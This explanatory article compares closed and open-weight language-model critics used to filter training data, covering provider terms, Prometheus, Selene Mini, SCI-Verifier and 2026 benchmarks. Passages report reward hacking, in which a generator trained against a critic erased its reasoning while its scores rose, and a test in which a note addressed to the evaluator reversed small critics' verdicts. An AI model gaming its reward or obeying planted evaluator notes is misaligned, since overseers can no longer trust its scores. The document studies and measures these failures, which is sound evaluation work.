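Anthropic's examples did not include scoring training data, and there is no evidence that the policy affected any filter. But a filter would be particularly vulnerable to a hidden change of this kind, because an inaccurate score looks the same as an accurate one, whereas bad code often fails when a programmer runs it.

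Some outsiders cannot repeat the filtering even while the critic is available, because its provider does not serve their country. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and OpenAI bars use outside its list of supported countries. If an open project has contributors in several countries, some of them may be unable to run its filtering script.

A project can limit the damage by saving every verdict with the prompt, the date and the exact name of the model. It should also keep the labelled sample on which it measured the critic's error rates, and rerun the critic on that sample whenever the critic changes. A downloaded open-weight critic avoids most of these problems because its weights stay the same as long as someone keeps the file, though different software or hardware can still change a few verdicts.

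### Data that may not leave the organisation

A hospital that wants to train a model on its patients' questions, or a law firm on its correspondence, may not be free to send the examples to another company. The standard commercial contracts address part of this problem by limiting how the provider can use the data. Anthropic's bars it from training models on what customers send or receive, and OpenAI's bars it from using that content to improve its services unless the customer agrees. Consumer terms can be different. For example, Terms.Law, a site that compares providers' terms, reads Anthropic's as allowing training on consumer chats unless the user turns it off, so a personal account is a poor place to test a scoring prompt on private examples.

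A provider that promises not to train on a customer's data may still store it, so some organisations negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after it has answered. Anthropic now reserves the right to override such agreements for models it designates as "Covered Models". For those models, it can keep the customer's inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if the customer uses a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Google's. A project that has cleared its data for one Claude model under a zero-retention agreement should therefore check again before switching to another.

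OpenAI does not let customers process health information protected by US law unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum, and even then not every service is suitable. Someone preparing a medical dataset would have to sign the addendum, remove everything that identifies patients, or use another critic.

An open-weight critic keeps data inside the organisation only if it runs on machines that the organisation controls. If another company hosts it, the examples still go to that company, and its terms determine who may keep or read them. Running the critic locally brings back the hardware costs that a closed service avoids, but it may be the only option for data that is not allowed to leave the organisation.

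### When the examples contain harmful text

Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests have to train it on such requests, paired with safe responses. To judge whether a response refuses properly, the critic must read the request too, which might be a question about making a poison. A safeguard on the critic may block the question, even though the project is trying to make its model safer.

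In the description of Claude Fable 5 that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that users can see its interventions for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, but not its limits on model development. It also says that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model under the hidden limits, which implies that it can under the visible interventions. If that happened in a filter, a different critic would score some of the most sensitive examples, and it might be stricter or more lenient than Fable 5.

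A pipeline that treats a missing score as a failing one does more harm. Suppose 200 of 10,000 examples teach a model to refuse requests about dangerous chemicals, and the critic's safeguards stop it from scoring half of them. The project would lose 1% of its data but half of its examples on that subject. The overall share of examples kept would barely change, so the loss would be easy to miss, much like AlpaGasus's loss of coding examples.

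The script should therefore record blocked requests separately from low scores and note which model gave each verdict. People can then check the blocked examples, or an open-weight critic can score them. Open-weight chat models refuse some requests too, but a project can fine-tune its own copy to grade such text. A project using a closed model has to ask the owner for access. Anthropic, for example, runs optional programs that give approved customers access to certain restricted capabilities. It can change or end that access with whatever notice the program's terms provide.

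## How are open critics trained?

To train a critic, developers collect instructions and responses, including bad ones, and obtain a verdict on each response. They put these examples in a fixed prompt format and fine-tune an open-weight model to produce the verdict. The verdicts can come from a closed model, people, a comparison with known answers or another open-weight model. Their source largely determines what the critic can learn, because fine-tuning passes on the source's mistakes along with its standards.

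### One training example

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) set out a format that later critics reused. The invented example below uses the question about the train's arrival time.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Comment in detail on the response, using only the rubric. Then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. |
| Instruction | A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive? |
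| Response to evaluate | Happy to help! Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50, and another 35 minutes makes it 17:15. Your train arrives at 17:15. Have a lovely trip! |
| Reference answer (score 5) | 17:25. Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50, and 35 minutes after that is 17:25. |
| Rubric | Does the response give the right time and show how to work it out? 1: Wrong time or none, with no working. 2: Wrong time, but a sound method. 3: Right time, with no working. 4: Right time, but the working is hard to follow. 5: Right time and clear working. |
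| Output: feedback | The response uses the right method and adds the two hours correctly. It then makes a mistake in adding 35 minutes to 16:50, so the arrival time is ten minutes too early. The friendly tone does not affect the score. |
| Output: score | 2 |

The first five parts are the input, and the model learns to write the last two. The training loss covers only those two parts. In Prometheus, also training the model to predict the input made its judgments worse.

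The feedback comes before the score and can therefore influence it, unlike the explanations in AlpaGasus. A fixed marker separates the two so that a script can find the score. This matters because the Llama 2 chat models that the team started from often failed to give a score that a script could read.

With a reference answer, the critic does not have to solve the problem itself. Requiring one is awkward for filtering, however, because a project that already had an excellent answer to every instruction could train on those answers.

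### A small critic trained on human judgments

Researchers used small critics to filter a large model's output before ChatGPT existed. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used the closed model GPT-3 to write 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. People marked 10,000 of them as correct or incorrect, one person per statement. The paper used 8,000 of these labels to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large as the critic, a much smaller open model that classifies text rather than writing it, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

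The critic gave each statement a confidence score, so the team could trade quantity for accuracy by moving the cut-off. They trained GPT-2 XL on several versions of the data and had crowdworkers judge both the data and the trained models:

| Training data | Statements | Acceptable statements | Trained model's acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
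| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the same test, so every student in the table outperformed the model that generated most of their data. Judging by the figures, the strict filter kept about 47% of the acceptable statements and 6% of the others. Despite this loss of good data, the trained model improved by nine points. West and colleagues did not train on a random subset of the same size, but discarding 62% of the data at random would probably not produce such a gain. The share of clearly distinct statements also rose from 68% to 80%, so filtering didn't make the data more repetitive.

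The critic worked better when it evaluated the two halves of a statement together. For example, "X cannot find his shirt" and "X is wearing a shirt" are both plausible, but the second does not follow from the first. A version that evaluated each half separately reached an average precision of 87, compared with 94 for the full critic and 79 for random guessing.

A critic can learn its standards from human verdicts instead of from a closed model, but human labels are cheap only when the task is quick. The team paid its crowdworkers $0.17 per task, a rate at which 10,000 labels would cost $1,700. An expert needs far longer to judge a long answer about tax law, and a critic trained on short statements about daily life would not help with that task. Projects can share the expense by publishing their labels. NVIDIA made *HelpSteer3* with Scale AI and Translated, and its licence allows anyone to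 reuse it with credit. A critic trained on labels without explanations also cannot explain its scores, which makes its mistakes harder to find.

### Prometheus and verdicts from GPT-4

For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues wrote 50 scoring rubrics and had GPT-4 expand the set to 1,000, then write 20 instructions with reference answers for each rubric. For each instruction and each score from 1 to 5, they asked GPT-4 to write a response that deserved that score and feedback explaining why. This produced 100,000 examples, 20,000 for each score. The prompt also fixed the number of sentences in each response, so the critic had little chance to learn that longer responses score higher. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this data.

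This method supplies many bad responses, which a strong model seldom writes unless asked. But each label is the score the team requested rather than a rating of the response GPT-4 wrote. If GPT-4 wrote a response worth a 3 when asked for a 2, the critic learned the wrong score. GPT-4 also made these errors on purpose, and a generator's accidental errors may be harder to spot.

Prometheus could only score responses one at a time. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) added pairwise judging by reusing the same data. Each of the 20,000 instructions had five responses, which form ten pairs, so the dataset gave 200,000 pairs. The existing scores determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4 wrote a new explanation comparing the two responses.

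The team fine-tuned one copy of an open model to score single responses and another to compare pairs, then merged their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged critic is an average:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here θ_d is a weight from the scoring critic, θ_p is the corresponding weight from the pairwise critic, and α sets the balance between them. The released critics, based on Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, use a refinement of this formula. With Mixtral, the merged critic's scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.670 on average, compared with 0.625 for the critic trained only on scoring and 0.595 for one trained on both tasks at once. Its accuracy on pairs was 79.2%, about four points above the alternatives. Merging two critics trained on the same task did not help, so the gain probably came from combining the tasks. The team could not fully explain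 why merging worked better than joint training.

Prometheus 2 gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two responses. Its training did not cover ten-point scales, checklists or rankings of five responses. With only five possible scores, a filtering threshold can be too coarse, as it was with Claude 2 in the AlpaGasus experiments.

Projects can run either Prometheus critic without OpenAI, but both critics learned their standards from GPT-4.

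### How Selene Mini learns from wrong verdicts

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a critic that learned both which verdicts to copy and which to avoid, whereas the Prometheus critics learned only from verdicts to copy. The company Atla built it by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. The datasets already contained verdicts, given as scores, choices between two responses, or class labels such as yes and no.

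The pipeline created a wrong verdict for each correct one by reversing choices and yes-or-no labels and by moving scores at least two points, so a correct score of 2 became a 4 or a 5. A language model, which the paper does not name, then wrote a critique supporting each verdict. One example from the Prometheus data asks for a funny author's note for a comic mystery novel. The response contains no jokes. The correct evaluation calls it bland and gives it a 1, while the wrong one praises its humour and gives it a 3.

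Atla filtered the data both before and after writing the critiques. It first used the open reward model ArmoRM to remove weak examples from four of the largest datasets. It tested the filter by training on filtered and random subsets of equal size. Filtering clearly helped with some datasets and made little difference to others, so Atla set the threshold separately for each. Once the critiques were written, a prompted model checked whether each one supported its verdict. The critique and verdict disagreed in 23.7% of the wrong evaluations and 0.8% of the correct ones, perhaps because it is harder to argue for a false conclusion. Atla then removed the correct evaluations whose critique and verdict disagreed.

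In 70% of the training pairs, the evaluations contained both a critique and a verdict; the other 30% had only verdicts. The training loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The first part is the DPO loss, with the correct evaluation as the preferred response. This loss can fall even if both evaluations become less likely, as long as the gap between them grows. The second part is the negative log-likelihood of the correct evaluation, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. Minimizing it directly raises that evaluation's probability. Atla set α to 1. Training took 16 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

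Atla tested the critic on 11 benchmarks that it had not used for training, including RewardBench, a pairwise comparison test. The averages below weight scoring, pairwise comparison and classification equally. They combine correlations with accuracies, so they are useful only for ranking.

| Critic | Average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.782 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.779 | 0.846 |
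| Selene Mini, 8B | 0.756 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.743 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.660 | 0.750 |

Fine-tuning lifted the 8B model past GPT-4o mini, then a popular cheap critic. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B did better still with no special training as a critic, so a project with enough computing power may not need to fine-tune. Selene Mini also agreed with medical experts in 74% of cases, up from 64% for the original Llama model, and on a finance dataset the figure rose from 66% to 72%.

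A small fine-tuned critic is not necessarily better than a general model. *Atla Selene Mini* quotes a RewardBench score of 0.728 for Flow Judge, the critic that filtered the FineInstructions data. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B scores slightly higher.

None of these benchmarks tests whether Selene Mini selects good training data. Some of its own training examples come from the data that GPT-4, a closed model, generated for Prometheus.

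### Reasoning critics and checkable verdicts

The critics described so far learned by copying or comparing evaluations that somebody else had written. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers have more recently turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The critic writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches a trusted label. This way, it can discover ways of checking an answer that were not in its training examples.

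In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to decide whether an answer to a science question matched a reference answer. For example, a critic should accept 0.00716 m when the reference is 7.16 mm, even though a simple program might reject it.

Eight open-weight models wrote more than 100,000 responses, and the team had models rewrite some of the correct answers in equivalent forms. Five open-weight models labelled the results, and experts labelled 5,000 of the difficult cases. The team then removed examples on which the models strongly disagreed, which left a training set of 14,000. Most of these were labelled only by models, so the labels were not all certain, even though the task has a right answer.

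The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning. Large models wrote out their reasoning, and the team kept only short, well-structured explanations for the small critic to copy. In the second stage, the critic wrote several evaluations of each answer, and each evaluation received the reward

$$R = R_{\text{align}} + P$$

The first term rewards agreement with the label, though the paper does not give its numerical values. The second discourages long-winded reasoning:

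$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } n \le L \\ -\lambda\,\dfrac{n-L}{B} & \text{if } L < n \le L+B \\ -\infty & \text{if } n > L+B \end{cases}$$

Here n is the length of the evaluation in tokens, L is the maximum length without a penalty, B is the length of a buffer zone, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The paper lists L as 2,048 tokens and B as 1,024, so an evaluation of 2,560 tokens would receive a penalty of half of λ.

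Training then compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the critic evaluates an answer eight times, and a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If six verdicts are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict then gets an advantage A of 0.58, which makes the critic more likely to repeat it, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, the critic learns nothing from the comparison. The training method therefore filters out examples that are too easy or too hard. The team also balanced right and wrong answers so that the critic could not do well by always guessing the more common label.

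On two existing benchmarks, the 8B SCI-Verifier critic scored 93.0% and 90.3%, compared with 91.8% and 90.4% for GPT-5, a leading closed model at the time. The ordinary Qwen3 8B model scored 85.6% and 84.4% and wrote three to four times as many tokens. The critic outscored GPT-5 by 86.3% to 84.9% on the team's own benchmark, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data.

Both stages were necessary. Reinforcement learning worked poorly when applied directly to the base model, and leaving out the reasoning substantially reduced accuracy. The finished critic was also less sensitive to the wording of its prompt than the much larger Qwen3 235B. Changing the prompt lowered the critic's score on one benchmark by 0.6 points and Qwen3 235B's by 5.8.

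SCI-Verifier used no closed model for labelling, which makes it more independent than Prometheus. But its critic needs a reference answer, which makes it useful for sorting a generator's many attempts at a physics problem with a known solution, but not for judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

### When the verdict is right for the wrong reason

A critic that guesses between two verdicts will be right half of the time, and a reward based on the verdict alone is the same for a lucky guess as for sound reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore also rewards reasoning that matches people's reasons for a judgment. Its critic has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. It achieved state-of-the-art results in a comparison with other critics that write out their reasoning, ordinary reward models, and prompted general models. Rewarding both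 the verdict and the reasoning consistently worked better than rewarding the verdict alone.

Rewarding only the reasoning led the critic to give verdicts that contradicted its own arguments, so the reward needs separate terms for the reasoning and the verdict. This approach puts more information into each example instead of adding more examples. By contrast, GRAM-R², a rival critic, was built from more than a million preference and reasoning examples, which helped it most with knowledge and safety.

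A critic that explains its verdicts can still miss serious faults, and training a generator against it can make those faults more common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a critic for Indian languages. Its developers compared the critic's verdicts with model-generated labels but not with speakers' preferences, then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. After training, when the model was supposed to write in English, the share of its outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the source text instead.

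The critic also never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When the developers added a reward for keeping that reasoning short, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the critic's scores went up. A moderate target still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a maths competition, by more than 25 points. The developers left this branch out of the released model. A critic that filters a dataset once is less exposed to this problem, because the generator does not adapt to its scores. The same weaknesses could matter more if a project repeatedly retrains the generator on what the critic approves.

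### How strong must the teacher be?

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested how much worse a critic becomes when it learns from a weaker teacher. This matters because open critics would always depend on the best closed models if only those models could teach a good critic. The critic in *SAFE*, a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, checks another model's reasoning as it answers questions that require facts from several passages. After each step, the critic decides whether the passages support the claim. If they do not, it explains the error and suggests a correction.

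The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It planted errors in correct chains of reasoning and wrote a diagnosis and a correction for each one. The team also looked for mistakes that an early version of the critic kept making and had the teacher write more examples of those. The final training set had about 11,500 examples. In the main experiments, where five models answered the questions, the critic raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%.

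Kwon and colleagues then replaced the teacher with the smaller gpt-oss-20b and repeated the process. They tested three answering models on 300 questions each:

| Answering model | No critic | Critic taught by gpt-oss-20b | Critic taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.0% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.7% | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 78.7% | 83.0% |

The stronger teacher produced an average gain of 11.2 points and the weaker one 7.4, about two thirds as much. With 300 questions, the three-point gain for Qwen3 8B could be due to chance, but the other two gains are less likely to be. Even the smaller teacher had more parameters than the critic it taught, so the experiment does not show that a critic can learn equally well from a model weaker than itself.

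The set-up also made the critic's job easier than most data filtering, because the critic was given the relevant passages and checked one small claim at a time. It corrected answers as another model wrote them, rather than choosing training examples.

The quality of the training examples mattered as well as the strength of the teacher. Before training the critic, the team removed questions for which it could not find a complete chain of evidence in the passages. Adding 5,300 examples based on such questions enlarged the training set by almost half but lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points. With these examples, the critic learned to approve steps that the passages did not support.

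## Do open critics judge as accurately as closed ones?

The fine-tuned critics of 2023 came close to GPT-4 on tests that resembled their training data but fell far behind it on other tests. In tests from 2026, the best closed models are still the most accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones. But several open-weight models now beat some closed ones, and on one narrow task a small critic trained on human labels beat every general model tested. All these results measure the accuracy of the critics' verdicts, not the quality of models trained on the data they select.

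### Four critics from 2023

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with four fine-tuned critics of 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM choose between two responses, Prometheus scores one response at a time, and Auto-J does both.

| Test | Fine-tuned critics | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test | 82.4% (JudgeLM) | 84.2% |
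| PandaLM's own test | 69.0% (PandaLM) | 75.8% |
| Multi-turn dialogue (MT-Bench) | 48.7% to 55.2% | 66.9% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 53.0% to 70.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial set "Neighbor" | 16.5% to 23.1% | 64.2% |

GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, so the 82.4% measures how well JudgeLM imitates GPT-4. The gap was wider on PandaLM's test, which people labelled.

Each adversarial pair in LLMBar contains a correct answer and a wrong one that looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. The four critics scored below 25% on the Neighbor subset, where guessing would score 50%, so they mostly chose the more polished answer.

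The critics also adapted badly to new formats and criteria. Prometheus got 24.6% of JudgeLM's test right when it had to compare two responses directly, and 54.2% when it scored each response separately and the researchers compared the scores. On a test of made-up facts, a prompt about factual accuracy did not help Auto-J, which scored 58.3% with that prompt and 59.6% with its usual one. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. Chen and colleagues switched ChatGPT to a new criterion by rewriting its prompt, but a project could not have done the same with Auto-J.

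Huang and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's score on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. They take this as another sign that JudgeLM has lost flexibility, but the same change cut GPT-4's score on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the drop is weak evidence for their view.

### The claim that such critics are only classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned these language models into task-specific classifiers. Such a model sorts inputs by patterns in its training data and has largely lost the ability to follow new instructions.

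To test this, they trained three new models on each critic's training data. The first was Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, which learned to write its verdict as text. The second was also Vicuna 7B, but with a new final layer that could output only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about twenty times smaller.

The three models scored almost the same on JudgeLM's test (82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%), although the first Vicuna should have won if the ability to write and follow instructions helped with judging. Their results were also close on the Prometheus data, as was their accuracy on PandaLM's data. DeBERTa fell behind only on Auto-J's test, perhaps because many of the examples were longer than it could read. The three models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score between any two of them was 83 to 85, compared with 64 or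 65 between each of them and GPT-4.

The experiment shows that the training data largely determined the verdicts, whichever model learned from it. It does not by itself explain the failures on other tests, since a model could match a classifier on familiar examples and still handle new ones better. The evidence about new examples comes from the results on LLMBar and on new criteria.

The paper suggests that language models favour fluent answers because they learned to write fluently. That can only be part of the explanation, since DeBERTa scored just 26.9% on Neighbor. The training labels probably taught the same preference. Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini were later trained on several judging formats at once, which should reduce the problem, but a critic may still fail to follow a criterion it has never seen.

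### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger critic

Huang and colleagues' remedy, CascadedEval, keeps the fine-tuned critic for the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to GPT-4. To measure how sure it is, they use entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation and high when it spreads the probability out:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

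T is the number of tokens in the critic's evaluation, and p_t(v) is the probability the critic gives token v at position t. If the evaluation is a single token, A or B, and the critic gives A 95% and B 5%, the entropy is 0.20. With 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67.

Some text is easy for any model to predict, so CascadedEval subtracts the entropy the model had on the same evaluation before fine-tuning. A large drop in entropy suggests that the example resembles the critic's training data.

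When GPT-4 judged the half of the examples that each model was less certain about, average accuracy over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5% for JudgeLM and from 69.1% to 77.2% for Auto-J. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9% at twice the API cost. The subtraction made little difference. On the half of the examples where JudgeLM was most certain, its average score was 65.3 with it and 65.4 without it.

More recent versions of the idea use decision models, which answer a fixed-format question with a probability and write no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. A rule that accepted only verdicts with at least 90% confidence would have kept 3,744 verdicts and set aside the other 1,106. In a separate comparison using one call per judgment, Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 2.1% of the time on RewardBench, an older test of preference judgments, and 6.5%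 of the time on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. The confident verdicts of GPT-6, a closed model, were wrong 3.5% of the time on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent the doubtful cases to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, sending 17% of the cases to Opus was enough to match its accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, sending 41% or 60%, depending on the decision model, still left accuracy two to three points below Opus's 94.4%. A cascade therefore saves the most calls to the stronger model when the cheap critic is already good at the task.

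*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold chosen for one kind of work does not carry over to another. Teams have to set it on a labelled sample of their own data. A cascade still depends on a closed model unless the stronger critic is open-weight or human.

### Results from 2026

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark built on fresh human prompts. A critic usually picks the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%.

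The table combines three studies. Subramanian published in November. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) dates from October and includes a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models in March and April.

| Study | Critic | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian, Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | Closed | 94.7% | 88.5% |
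| | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Closed | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Closed | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | General open-weight | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | General open-weight | 65.6% | 72.3% |
| | Clef | Open-weight decision model | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| | Kev-4B | Open-weight decision model | 66.6% | 57.3% |
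| *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Oct 2026 | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Fine-tuned critic | 76.4% | 87.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | General open-weight | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| Norman and colleagues, Mar–Apr 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 96.4% | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 95.6% | |
| | MiniMax M2.7 | General open-weight | 86.8% | |
| | Kimi K2.5 | General open-weight | 86.4% | |
| | GPT-5.4 | Closed | 81.2% | |

On JudgeBench, the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones in the table by eight to ten points, but the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K2.5 both beat GPT-5.4. Skywork, a reward model, scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on RewardBench 2. It does much worse on JudgeBench, perhaps because a reward model outputs a number without first working through the problem. None of the three studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading closed and open-weight models of December 2026.

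Comparisons between studies are rough because prompts and samples differ. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports 79.0% for a Skywork critic on RewardBench 2, almost nine points below the figure in the table. Subramanian's RewardBench 2 sample has 300 prompts, so each score from that sample has a standard error of about two points.

Norman and colleagues also show how much depends on the choice of test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. They prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

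$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 83.6% of the time, but its κ was only 0.46. Correcting for chance does not fully explain the gap, since 83.6% agreement on a balanced two-way choice would give a κ of 0.67. The 83.6% figure leaves out cases that people called ties, and the κ probably includes them.

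Bias towards the first or second answer also varies among both open and closed models. On MT-Bench, the split between first and second answers differed from even by 0.4 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a request would not have exposed its bias.

### Reasoning and answer keys

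Letting a critic reason before its verdict affected its accuracy about as much as whether the model was open or closed. Reasoning added 8.7 points to GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score and 18.4 points to that of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, took 0.7 seconds. Subramanian tested the reasoning version with the answers in only one order, and had to cut off its reasoning to get many of the verdicts.

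A reference answer can make a small critic much more accurate. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each question, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Clef's JudgeBench score rose from 76.0% to 91.0% and Kev-4B's from 66.6% to 88.0%. The method suits pipelines that generate many responses to each question, because the responses can share one reference. With 16 responses per question, judging a question with Jev cost half a cent, compared with 13 cents for Opus. The method still relies on a closed model for the hardest part, writing the reference, and Subramanian did not test references written by an open model.

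Checklists of yes-or-no questions also helped the weaker decision models. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote some of the questions for each prompt. With the checklists, Clef's score on LLMBar rose from 64.0% to 81.1% and Kev-4B's from 71.8% to 81.1%. The critics of 2023 had averaged between 31% and 37% over the five sets.

More seriously, the small open models were easy to fool. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of the wrong response in each pair. This reversed 17.7% of Clef's correct verdicts, 32.2% of Kev-4B's and 77.3% of those from Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. It reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the closed models' correct verdicts. Some hosted decision models resisted as well as the closed models did, so small critics need not have this weakness. A project whose examples include text from users or the web should run a test like this before trusting any critic.

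### A vendor's claim to have beaten GPT-5.2

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b overtook the closed GPT-5.2 on RewardBench 2. Together AI sells the hosting and fine-tuning services used in the experiment. The test had 297 pairs of responses:

| Critic | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.62% | not tuned |
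| gpt-oss-120b | 57.91% | 62.63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62.63% | 61.28% |

The winner led by one percentage point, or three pairs, which is far too few to show which model is better. Qwen3 235B did just as well without tuning, and tuning made it slightly worse.

The scoring also put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage. Each critic judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts became ties, which counted as incorrect. GPT-5.2 had 71 ties, and untuned Qwen3 235B had 48. When GPT-5.2 picked a winner, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for both untuned Qwen3 235B and untuned gpt-oss-120b.

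The training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, with no overlap between them. This is a fair way to measure adaptation to one kind of data, but it provides little evidence about performance on other data. Oddly, the published sample of the training data trains the model to write the better response to a user's question and contains no verdict, so any gain in judging would be indirect.

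Together AI describes RewardBench 2's labels as human choices, but according to DigitalOcean, a cloud company, they come from several sources, including programs that check constraints, GPT-4o's judgments of safety, and manual checks. In the Focus category, which response counts as better depends on how the responses were generated. Together AI's four untuned critics averaged only 10% there. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, the much smaller Qwen3-32B picked the right response in 82.7% of RewardBench 2 pairs, so Together AI's prompt and the way it handled ties probably explain much of why its scores were low.

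The experiment suggests that two large open-weight models performed about as well as GPT-5.2 in this set-up, but it does not show that fine-tuning made either one better than GPT-5.2.

### Narrow tasks with human labels

Better evidence for fine-tuning comes from a task that general models handle badly. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. For 258 conversations, they put the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions on six questions, such as which read more naturally, and could call a tie. In half of the comparisons, the advertisement was labelled as sponsored.

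The team trained Qwen3-8B on part of these judgments with DPO and tested it on conversations it had not seen. Eight larger models received only a prompt:

| Critic | Advertisement labelled | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.25% | 36.52% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 47.23% | 49.87% |
| Best of the eight larger models | 48.14% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.32% (GPT-5.4) |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.54% | 55.76% |

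The trained critic led by 2.40 and 5.44 points, and neither lead is likely to be due to chance. It also beat a majority vote of all eight models. Kimi K3 came within a point of the best closed model, so training on the task mattered more than the choice between open and closed.

Even the most consistent of the larger models gave conflicting verdicts on 24% of comparisons when the two versions swapped places. Most of these models strongly preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer, whereas people preferred it late in the answer when it was unlabeled.

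An accuracy of 50% to 56% on a three-way choice is still modest, and the critic may have learned little more than which positions people like. The main comparison has no baseline that simply predicts the most popular position. This critic may well be what Huang and colleagues call a task-specific classifier, which is fine if a project needs only that task done.

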